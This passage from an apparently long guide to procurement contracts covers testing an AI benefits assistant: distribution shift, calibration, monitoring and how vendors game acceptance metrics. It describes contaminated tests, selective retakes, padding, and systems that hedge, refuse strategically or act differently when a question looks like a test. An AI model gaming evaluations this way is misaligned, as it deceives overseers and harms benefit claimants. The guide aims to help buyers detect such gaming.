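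NIST published three relevant documents in 2026, none of which sets a pass mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, AI 800-2, in January. It is a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment by March 31. AI 800-3, a statistical report by Keller and colleagues, followed in February and recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the third, an August draft of AI 200-2, as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organization's own goals.

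The NAAIMES guidance builds on AI 800-2 and is closer to what an outside tester needs. It advises testers to choose the number of items using power analysis (the kind of calculation that produced the 832 cases above), report the uncertainty in their results, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. But it doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, the two tasks where an agency writing a contract needs the most help.

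The network also recommends preregistration, which means fixing the method before collecting data. An agency can do this in its solicitation by publishing the population, the weights, the number of cases and the permitted number of errors, while keeping the questions sealed. Bidders can then calculate their chance of failing and price it into their bids.

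## Changes after the test: different cases and updated models

Once the benefits assistant has passed its acceptance test and is in service, caseworkers may ask it different questions, the legislature may amend the rules, and the vendor may replace the model. After any of these changes, the test result may no longer apply.

### How the cases can change

Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift. Suppose a system gets 2% of its answers wrong on routine cases and 12% on complex ones. In the test, 80% of its answers were on routine cases, so its selective error was 4%. Then a factory closes, many families with irregular income apply, and only half the answers are on routine cases. Selective error rises to 7%, although the system hasn't changed. It exceeds a 5% limit once complex cases make up more than 30% of the answers.

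Coverage can also fall when the mix of questions changes. If a system answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of complex ones, its coverage is 88% when 80% of questions are routine. When only 50% are routine, coverage drops to 77.5%, which is below an 80% minimum.

A system that states 96% confidence beside every answer is perfectly calibrated in this test. In service, where 93% of its answers are right, it is overconfident by 3 points. A system that states 98% on routine cases and 88% on complex ones stays calibrated at any mix of the two. With this system, the agency's 90% threshold would send the complex cases to specialists. At the even mix, errors and referrals would then cost $4,800 per 1,000 cases, compared with $5,600 for the system that states 96% and answers everything.

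The agency should therefore check calibration within each stratum, but this protects it only while the cases in a stratum stay similar to those tested. If the "complex" cases used to involve two part-time jobs and now involve a failing family farm, the 88% figure may be wrong too.

A new frequency of outcomes, or label shift, matters for tools that predict an event. Suppose a tool estimates the chance that an applicant will prove eligible, and the share who do rises from r = 50% in the test to r′ = 70% in service. The tool's figures are now too low, and the correction is

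new odds = old odds × [r′ ÷ (1 − r′)] ÷ [r ÷ (1 − r)]

A stated probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 3.5, or a probability of 78%. The correction assumes that eligible and ineligible applicants each still resemble their counterparts in the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on models built for fast decisions, describes the same correction and notes that calibration usually degrades faster than accuracy.

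Researchers call it concept drift when the right answer to a question changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that people adopt as slang for something good. For the agency, the usual cause would be an amended rule. In the earlier example, a client who spends $60 a month on bus fares to a clinic can deduct the part above $35. If the state raises that amount to $45, "She can deduct $25" becomes wrong. Because the question hasn't changed, a system that still relies on the old rule will give the same answer as before, with the same confidence.

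### Reweighting the test results

An agency that knows its new mix of cases can estimate the new error rate from the old test. It weights each case by dividing that type's share of cases in service by its share of the test. Suppose the test had 800 answers on routine cases, with 16 wrong, and 200 on complex cases, with 24 wrong. If the two types are equally common in service, the weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for routine cases and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for complex ones. The weighted number of errors is 16 × 0.625 + 24 × 2.5 = 70 in 1,000, so the estimated error rate is 7%.

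The estimate is less precise than the original because half of it now rests on 200 cases. The usual measure of the loss is

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

which here is 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. The old test is worth about 640 cases drawn from the new mix. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes errors are equally variable in both strata. Complex answers go wrong more often, which brings the true figure down to about 470. If only 50 of the 1,000 test cases had been complex, the formula would give 190.

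Reweighting also corrects only for recorded differences. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) points out that standard adjustments ignore unobserved differences, and derives worst-case bounds that depend on how strong those differences might be. For example, if caseworkers memorize the easy rules and consult the assistant only when they're stuck, the questions will get harder within both strata, and the weights won't account for the change.

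Reweighting also cannot fix a question whose correct answer has changed. After the amendment, the old answer key still lists "$25" as correct, whatever weight the question gets. Specialists have to correct the key and regrade the affected questions.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some vendors may offer a statistical guarantee instead, based on conformal prediction. This method gives a list of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version has three steps:

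1. Take 99 graded cases and give each a score for how poorly the model rated the right answer, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to that answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the cutoff.
3. For a new case, list every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of meeting the cutoff. This is true no matter how bad the model is, though a bad model will produce long lists.

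The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases are equally likely to appear in any order. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. On a general knowledge test, its method came closer to the promised rate than the standard method did, but like other reweighting methods, it depends on the weights capturing the relevant differences between the old and new cases.

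Even if the cases remain similar to those in the test, the guarantee applies to all cases together, not specifically to those the system chooses to answer. Suppose the system's lists of candidate answers miss the right answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and it answers only the 500 cases with a single candidate. If 90 of the misses are among those 500, the system is wrong in 18% of the cases it answers (its selective error), even though the 90% guarantee has held. When a bid offers "guaranteed 90% coverage" in this statistical sense, "coverage" means the share of lists that contain the right answer, not the share of cases the system answers.

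### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a purchased model that did worse in use is Epic Systems' model for warning of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic, which sells medical records software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals and reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it, so guessing would get 50%.

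In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 63%. The model sent an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what to count. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital whose contract defined sepsis would have had a much stronger complaint.

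The hospitals also differed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 65%. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, in line with or above Epic's own figures of 83% to 86%. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 on a 100-point scale at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, even if the model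 ranked patients well by risk. The same could happen to a county that copied another county's confidence threshold for benefits questions.

### Calibration and abstention in recent models

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, was 91% accurate on familiar kinds of task. When it sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, its accuracy was 55% and its calibration error rose from 8 points to 40. Extra training and recalibration on the familiar tasks reduced its average calibration error on unfamiliar cases from 18 points to 8.

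The researchers then gave each model several rules for abstaining, all aimed at a selective error of 10%. They ran 27 tests per model, using nine shifted sets of cases and three training runs.

| Abstention rule | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10% error | Cases answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10% error | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
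| Learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Conformal lists with one candidate | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |

The thresholds in the top two rows had passed a statistical test much like the upper-bound rule for acceptance, so a rigorous test before delivery did not prevent failures afterwards. The learned score did better, probably because it also used the number of options and the gap between the best two.

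Abstention helps less as new cases differ more from familiar ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but the rate fell below 2% when the model answered only the 40% of sentences it was most confident about. On somewhat different text, the rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when the model answered only a small share of sentences. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal could be used to identify a usefully large group of good answers.

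A correction that works in the test can make calibration worse on different cases. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method calibrated well on familiar questions but did worse than the models' uncorrected token probabilities on other kinds of mathematics problem.

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones a vendor would probably offer, and Saeed's larger model was affected less than the smaller one. But size doesn't remove the problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third of the usual video frames and found its confidence changed only modestly. Similarly, a benefits assistant that lost access to half its manual might sound almost as sure as before.

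### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors update models to fix faults, cut costs or add abilities, and an update can change which questions a system answers. Version pinning is a contract term that requires the vendor to run a specific version and get the agency's consent before replacing it.

The contract has to name a specific version of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that all offer versioned names. Many also offer aliases, which point to whatever version is current. The alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one tested in the published safety evaluations.

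Pinning the model also doesn't stop the rest of the system from changing. The vendor's instructions to the model, the search index, the safety filters and the confidence threshold can all affect the answers, so the contract should list them too. The host can also affect the answers. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, and a new filter could turn good answers into policy refusals.

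Unannounced changes do seem to happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months, the test found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year of tracking. None were among OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change, but the threshold for flagging one was strict enough that most of the 37 were probably real. The test would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services on one large marketplace returned, and it can't show whether a change made the answers worse.

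A contract can also pin a model version only until the vendor retires it. Zava notes that Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Those 61 days are enough for an agency to test a replacement if it has graded questions ready, but very tight if its specialists must write them first. GSA's clause gives federal buyers a period of access to the successor so they can test it.

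*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that buyers treat an update like any other software change and block it until it passes set tests. *RADE* (2026) advises using both a fixed set of questions, which makes versions comparable, and a fresh set that reflects new kinds of case. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests on which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or abstaining. Suppose each version answers 880 of 1,000 questions, but the new one abstains on 30 that the old one answered and answers 30 that the old one abstained on. Coverage stays at 88%, but drift is 6%, and specialists can review the 60 questions on which the versions differ.

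The measure misses answers that change from right to wrong, so the agency should compare the two versions' answers question by question. Suppose both versions answer the same 880 questions, and the old one gets 30 wrong and the new one 42. Those totals alone could easily be due to chance. But if the new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects only 8 of the old one's errors, the evidence that it is worse is much stronger. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that bad would happen about 2% of the time.

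A retest that is too small can block good updates. Saeed and colleagues accepted an update only if it did significantly better on 80 new questions. For the larger model, this rule rejected an update for financial news in all three runs, and methods that always updated ended up 3 to 7 points more accurate on that task. The agency could reasonably accept an update that does no worse than the current model if the vendor has a good reason for it and the test is large enough to detect real harm.

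The agency also needs written permission to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

### Recalibrating on the agency's own cases

If a retest shows that the answers are still good but the confidence figures are wrong, the vendor can correct the figures without changing the model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every stated probability by one number, T. With T = 2, a stated 99% becomes 91% and a stated 90% becomes 75%.

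Estimating a single number takes little data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites research in which 50 graded cases from the new population recovered most of the lost calibration. But showing that the corrected system meets a 5% error limit takes at least 59 cases. Saeed and colleagues found that thresholds based on 160 cases were fragile. After one such adjustment, the smaller model exceeded its 10% error limit on familiar tasks.

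The parties should agree in advance who owns the correction. Under the March draft of GSA's clause, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, the government would own its data and any "Custom Developments". Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* describes that term as broad enough to include modifications, although the vendor keeps the underlying model. The government would therefore probably own a correction fitted to the agency's cases.

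Owning the correction is of little use on its own, because T = 2 for one model may be badly wrong for its successor. The graded cases and the log of uncorrected confidence figures are more useful. Any later vendor can use the cases to fit a new correction, and the agency can use the log to check the old one. The agency should ask for copies of both before the contract ends. According to Zava, GSA's final clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom developments at closeout unless told otherwise in writing.

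A vendor may have developed its correction method for many customers and will reasonably refuse to hand it over. The agency doesn't need the method if it owns the fitted numbers and has the right to keep using them for as long as it uses the system.

### Monitoring in service

The most reliable check is an audit sample. Each month, software picks 100 answers at random and specialists grade them, which costs $800 if each answer takes $8 of specialist time. Suppose the agency raises an alarm at 8 or more wrong answers. If the system's true error rate is 3.4%, like Bid B's in the test, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any month and 22% over a year. If the true rate has risen to 7%, the chance of an alarm is 40% in any month and 79% within three months.

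The agency should therefore check a larger sample after an alarm before it imposes a penalty. It can also audit abstentions at almost no extra cost, because the specialists have already answered the referred questions. It only has to compare their answers with the ones the system logged but withheld.

Graders should work out the right answer before they see the system's. A specialist who reads a confident "$25" first may be less likely to notice that the rule has changed. Wong and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sepsis alerts, which may have prompted clinicians to order the tests and drugs that the study used to define sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

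For some questions, the agency learns the correct answer only when a family's appeal is decided, which may be months after the assistant answered. The agency can then use the logged confidence figures to score those answers. But appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because families have a reason to appeal when they are wrongly refused benefits but not when they are paid too much.

Drift alarms are faster because they need no graded answers. They monitor the questions, the system's stated confidence or its answers for changes. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, several alarms detected nearly every change to a new subject within about 20 cases. When only the frequency of each category changed, alarms based on confidence or question content almost never went off. An alarm that counted how often the model chose each category detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 cases.

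That alarm also went off in 6% to 10% of the sequences in which nothing had changed, although the researchers had aimed for 5%. If each sequence represented a day's questions, a 10% rate would mean a false alarm every two working weeks, and staff might soon ignore the alarm. The contract should set the false alarm rate for a stated period, and the vendor should show that the alarm meets it on the agency's own past questions.

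Making the system more cautious after an alarm helps, but not always enough. On general knowledge questions, a stricter threshold cut the share of sequences with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

None of these alarms would detect the change to the bus-fare rule, because the questions and answers would look the same as before. The agency usually knows when a rule will change, so a calendar works better. From the effective date, the system should refer every question that depends on the old rule until the vendor has shown that the system applies the new one.

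### Who should bear the risk

Vendors have a strong argument against promising an error rate for any mix of cases. The agency decides who may use the assistant and for what, and the vendor doesn't write the benefit rules. If the agency tells caseworkers to handle routine questions themselves, the vendor's error rate could rise from 4% to nearly 12% with no fault in the product. A vendor that promised 5% for any mix would have to charge for that risk or make its system abstain on most complex questions, and either would hurt the agency.

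The agency can answer that it is buying help with future cases and has no use for a good score on last year's. The vendor knows much more than the agency about where its system is weak, and it can spread the cost of improvements over many customers. If the agency bears all the risk, the vendor also has little reason to build a system that becomes less confident on unfamiliar cases, which is the property the agency most needs. The families who lose benefits because of a wrong answer can't influence either party's choices.

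Both arguments are right about different changes, so the contract should divide the risk according to who can control or prepare for each one.

| Change | Vendor's responsibility | Agency's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of cases | Meet a separate error limit in each stratum | Pay for the extra errors and referrals that a harder mix brings |
| New frequency of outcomes | Recalibrate at its own expense | Supply graded cases |
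| Amended rule | Apply the new rule within a fixed period of notice | Supply the new text and corrected answers; bear errors until the period ends |
| New model or settings | Bear all resulting errors; pay for the retest | Keep a test ready |

An agency that can't afford a separate test for each stratum could instead accept an overall limit that applies within a range of case mixes. For the system with error rates of 2% and 12%, a 5% limit could work if complex cases made up at most 25% of answers. Outside that range, the parties would reweight the results to the agreed mix.

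If errors rise and the parties disagree about the cause, they can often settle the dispute by rerunning the original test questions, with the answer key corrected for any new rules. If the system does as well as it did at acceptance, the cases have probably changed. If it does clearly worse, the vendor has probably changed something, whether or not it sent a notice.

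## How vendors can game the metrics, and terms that prevent it

Every limit in the contract depends on the test result accurately describing the system the caseworkers will use. But a vendor whose payment depends on that result may find it cheaper to improve the result than to improve the system. It can do this by changing how results are counted or by gaining an unfair advantage in the test.

### Changing how the results count

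The simplest way to look calibrated is to print the same figure, the system's expected accuracy, beside every answer. Hartline and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which every true probability lies between one-third and two-thirds. If the tester calculates calibration error without bins, an honest forecaster's error is at least 33 points, while a forecaster who always states 50% has an error close to zero. The agency then loses the signal it needs to refer doubtful answers. The tactic is easy to spot because the log contains one figure, or a narrow cluster of them, and a contract can prevent it by requiring a minimum skill.

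A vendor can also meet an error limit by having its system abstain on hard cases. A coverage floor in each stratum limits this, but the vendor can easily evade the floor if the contract doesn't count replying with a question as abstaining. For example, a system could ask "How much does she spend on travel?" when the caseworker has already given the bus fares. This wastes the caseworker's time and keeps a risky answer out of the results. When a system asks for more facts, the tester should not supply them, and should count the test question as unanswered unless the specialists marked it in advance as missing a fact.

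Vendors can also use policy refusals to meet a contract's limits if the contract excludes those refusals from the results. Suppose a system answers 840 of 1,000 questions and gets 60 wrong. The contract sets a 5% error limit and an 80% coverage floor, so the system fails the error limit. The vendor then adds a usage rule against advice on medical costs, which blocks 90 questions, including 40 that the system would have got wrong.

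| | Without the rule | With it, refusals excluded | With it, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 840 of 1,000 | 750 of 910 | 750 of 1,000 |
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Selective error | 7.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Coverage | 84% | 82.4% | 75% |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The refusals might save the agency money, because the system was so often wrong on those questions, but specialists now get 250 questions in every 1,000 and the agency has staffed for 200. The vendor could also drop the rule after the test, and the errors would come back. The contract should therefore keep every answerable question in the denominator, including those that end in a time-out or an error message. It should also require the vendor to list its usage rules before the test and to get the agency's consent before changing them. If refusals jump between the pilot and the test, the agency has good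 reason to check the logs.

Hedging can fool a grader in a similar way. Suppose a system has two plausible answers to each of 100 questions. If it picks one, it is right 50 times. If it gives both ("$25, or $60 if the full fare counts"), the right amount appears in 90 replies, and a grader who accepts it anywhere in the reply will record 40 fewer errors, even though the caseworker still has to guess which amount is right. To detect this, the agency can ask a second grader what a caseworker would enter in the case file after reading only the reply. The contract can also require the system to put one final answer in a separate field, and require graders to mark only that field. A field with two answers would count as a hedged non-answer.

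A vendor can lower its measured error rate by adding easy questions to the test. A system with 60 errors in 900 answers has a selective error of 6.7%, but 400 extra questions that any system would get right bring it down to 4.6%. The agency then pays for a system that does worse on its real caseload than on the test. The agency can prevent this by drawing the cases itself and fixing the weights. If a vendor did supply some of the questions, the agency can run a small model on them, and a near-perfect score would suggest that the vendor padded the test.

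If the error limit is a percentage of all claims, the system itself can lower its error rate by padding its answers with correct but trivial claims. If 20 of 500 claims are wrong, adding 500 claims like "SNAP is a federal program" cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%. This is another reason to count only claims that affect eligibility, the benefit amount or a deadline.

### Questions the system has already seen

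A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose a system's true selective error is 6%, and the contract allows 31 errors in 832 answers. Without contamination, the system would pass less than 1% of the time. If a quarter of the questions leaked and it now gets all of those right, it would pass about 16% of the time, and if half leaked, about 91%, but caseworkers would still get a 6% error rate.

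The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests for each fix. OpenAI released it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about each bug for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, while a judge model rated how much their replies revealed. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some bugs. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID.

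OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one task, the hidden test required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning recalled the software version that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are about 6% of the benchmark, enough to change which of two close competitors ranks higher.

Other measurements suggest larger effects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding tests that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Part of these gaps may exist because common problems are easier. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorization in footnotes to their 2026 coding scores but kept reporting the scores. In November, *Benchleaking Is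 Accelerating* (2026) reported that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, the versions before any later training.

Contamination can also be accidental. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, got into the training data of the model Soofi S. GPQA comes as a single set of questions, labeled "train" by default. The developers had tracked the model's scores throughout the final phase of training and noticed nothing unusual. They learned of the problem only after outsiders inspected the data, and then withdrew the scores.

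A system with search tools can find test answers without having memorized them. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding test, because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. The research group Epoch AI blocks network access when it runs the older test and deletes all the history recorded after each bug report, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. A benefits assistant needs the manual, so the agency can't block all access to documents. It can restrict the system to the manual during the test, log every document it opens, and keep the answer key off any connected computer.

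The agency can detect memorization with twin questions, which are copies of the sealed questions with one fact changed so that the answer changes too. If a client in the sealed question spends $60 a month on bus fares and the answer is $25, the twin could change the fares to $75, which makes the answer $40. A system that still answers $25 has probably memorized the original. If a system answered 96% of the originals correctly but only 88% of the twins, across 200 pairs, that would be strong evidence of a leak, provided the twins are no harder.

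A warranty against contamination has to define it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two Nvidia models, contains a usable definition, written for an AI model that screens training data. It distinguishes four kinds of overlap:

- a direct copy of the test question
- a paraphrase of the same problem
- answer leakage, where solving the training problem yields the test answer
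- method leakage, where only surface details or numbers differ

The screening model also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4, and the developers remove a training sample if a contaminating overlap scores 3 or more. A benefits contract could sensibly ban the first three kinds and allow method leakage. A system that learned from practice questions to subtract $35 from medical costs has learned the rule the agency wants it to learn.

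The vendor can't check its data for test questions it hasn't seen, and a reseller may not have access to the model provider's data. The warranty should therefore cover what the vendor controls, mainly that it neither sought the sealed questions nor trained on them. Using new questions protects the test better than any promise. Running the test also exposes the questions, because each one passes through the vendor's or its provider's servers. The contract should forbid keeping or training on them, and any retest should use a new set.

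### Confidence figures fitted to the test

A vendor that sees the test results before finalizing its confidence figures can make the figures match the results. Suppose it sorts 1,000 answers into ten groups of 100 and reports the share of correct answers in each group as that group's confidence. The calibration error is then zero, however well or badly the system performs. If the true share is around 85% in each group, a second test of the same size would show an error of about 4 percentage points from chance alone, and more if the cases had changed. Caseworkers would be relying on confidence figures that partly reflect chance in the first test.

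If a system does better on the test than on new cases, the vendor may have fitted its correction to the test questions. The contract should allow fitting only on the practice questions and require the vendor to deposit the finished correction, with its threshold, before the test. Both sides can later confirm that nobody has altered the file by checking its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file is edited.

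### Retakes

The upper-bound test on 832 answers gives a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor may try five times with new questions, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

Under the looser measured-error rule, a system with a true error of 6% has an 11% chance of passing a single test and about a 44% chance of passing at least one of five. Repeated testing raises the chance of a pass without improving the system, so the agency can end up with a bad system that has a valid pass certificate.

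Banning retakes would exclude some good vendors, since a system with a true error rate of 3% fails one test in ten. The agency can instead allow one retest and permit fewer errors on both tests.

| Rule, with 832 answers per test | True error 5%: chance of passing | True error 3%: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One test, at most 31 errors | 5% | 90% |
| Up to five tests, at most 31 errors each | 23% | Over 99% |
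| Up to two tests, at most 29 errors each | Under 5% | 97% |

The last rule is better than a single test for the good vendor and no worse for the agency, apart from the cost of about $15,700 for a second answer key. It works only if every attempt counts, including any the vendor abandons halfway. So the tester should keep a register of all runs, and the vendor should have to disclose any earlier runs on the same questions.

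### Private variants on a public ranking

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many private versions there and publish only one. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025.

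To measure how much luck this adds, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less reliable, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

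Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulations used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may submit private versions, and promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the developer's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Arena has an interest in defending its site, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking.

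Arena is right that the two copies' scores are consistent with equal quality, but a developer can exploit such chance differences by publishing only the higher score. With margins of error of about 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't answer the complaint, because the developer can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

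A lucky lead on a ranking site can shrink as new votes come in, but an acceptance test ends on a fixed day, so no later data corrects a lucky result. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. A contract can be stricter and allow only one version per bid, which the vendor must name before the test.

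### Testing one system and delivering another

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited a score of 1,417 on the same ranking for "an experimental chat version" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). People could only download a different version. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the tested model to please human voters (Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) described the tested model's replies as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

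Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up, VentureBeat reported. Meta said of the ranking that it experiments with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defense that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". When he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama, so his account may be secondhand.

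A vendor could do the same to the benefits agency without changing the model. It could run each test question 20 times and use the agreement between answers as its confidence signal, then run each question only once in service. If a run costs 2 cents, that saves 38 cents a question, or $38,000 on 100,000 questions. The caseworkers would get worse confidence figures than the agency tested. Published scores seldom come with enough detail for a buyer to notice such a switch. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish coding results with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them.

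The agency should therefore run the test through the same accounts and service that its caseworkers will use. GSA's March draft allowed this by covering the system "as deployed and configured". The agency should also add the model's effort setting to the settings that the contract already fixes. After launch, it can put 100 of the test questions to the live service and compare the answers and confidence figures with the originals. Models may also behave differently when a question is recognizable as a test, so the agency should send the questions in the same form as ordinary ones and mix them in.

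### Gaming and ordinary tuning

Tuning a system to a target is legitimate if the target is what the buyer wants. A vendor that calibrates on the 300 practice questions and sets its threshold at 90% is following the contract. It may also try 27 versions on those questions and submit the best, because the sealed test will then measure the chosen version fairly. Arena defended pre-release testing similarly in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

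The useful distinction is between improvements that carry over to new cases of the same kind and those that don't. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not appear in human votes. The result might satisfy a buyer who wanted replies to that kind of question, but if the model had mostly learned which style wins, it would not satisfy an agency that wants correct advice about benefits.

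Intent is much harder to prove than contamination or a changed setting, and the Soofi S case shows that a leak can happen unintentionally. So the contract should void a compromised test and require a new one, whatever the vendor intended. It can treat concealment separately, such as editing the logs or hiding an earlier run.

### What honest vendors object to in sealed tests

Even an honest vendor has reasons to dislike a test it can't see. The answer key may contain errors that the vendor has no chance to contest, and the questions may cover requirements that the specification never mentioned.

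Both faults are common in coding benchmarks. OpenAI had three experts check every problem in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it. It later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description did not give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding faults in about 30% of its public tasks.

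A benefits test could have the same faults. Its answer key might count "$25" as wrong because the reply doesn't name the form to fill in, even though the contract doesn't require that. Such mistakes last longer when the test is secret, because outsiders can't find them. GSA's clause lets the government keep its benchmarks secret, so a vendor might never learn why its system failed.

Vendors don't need to see the questions before the test to have a fair hearing afterwards. The agency can place the sealed set in escrow, which means that a neutral party, such as a university laboratory, holds it under agreed rules:

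1. Before the test, the agency publishes its rules for writing and marking questions, along with the practice questions. Vendors can object then to anything outside the specification.
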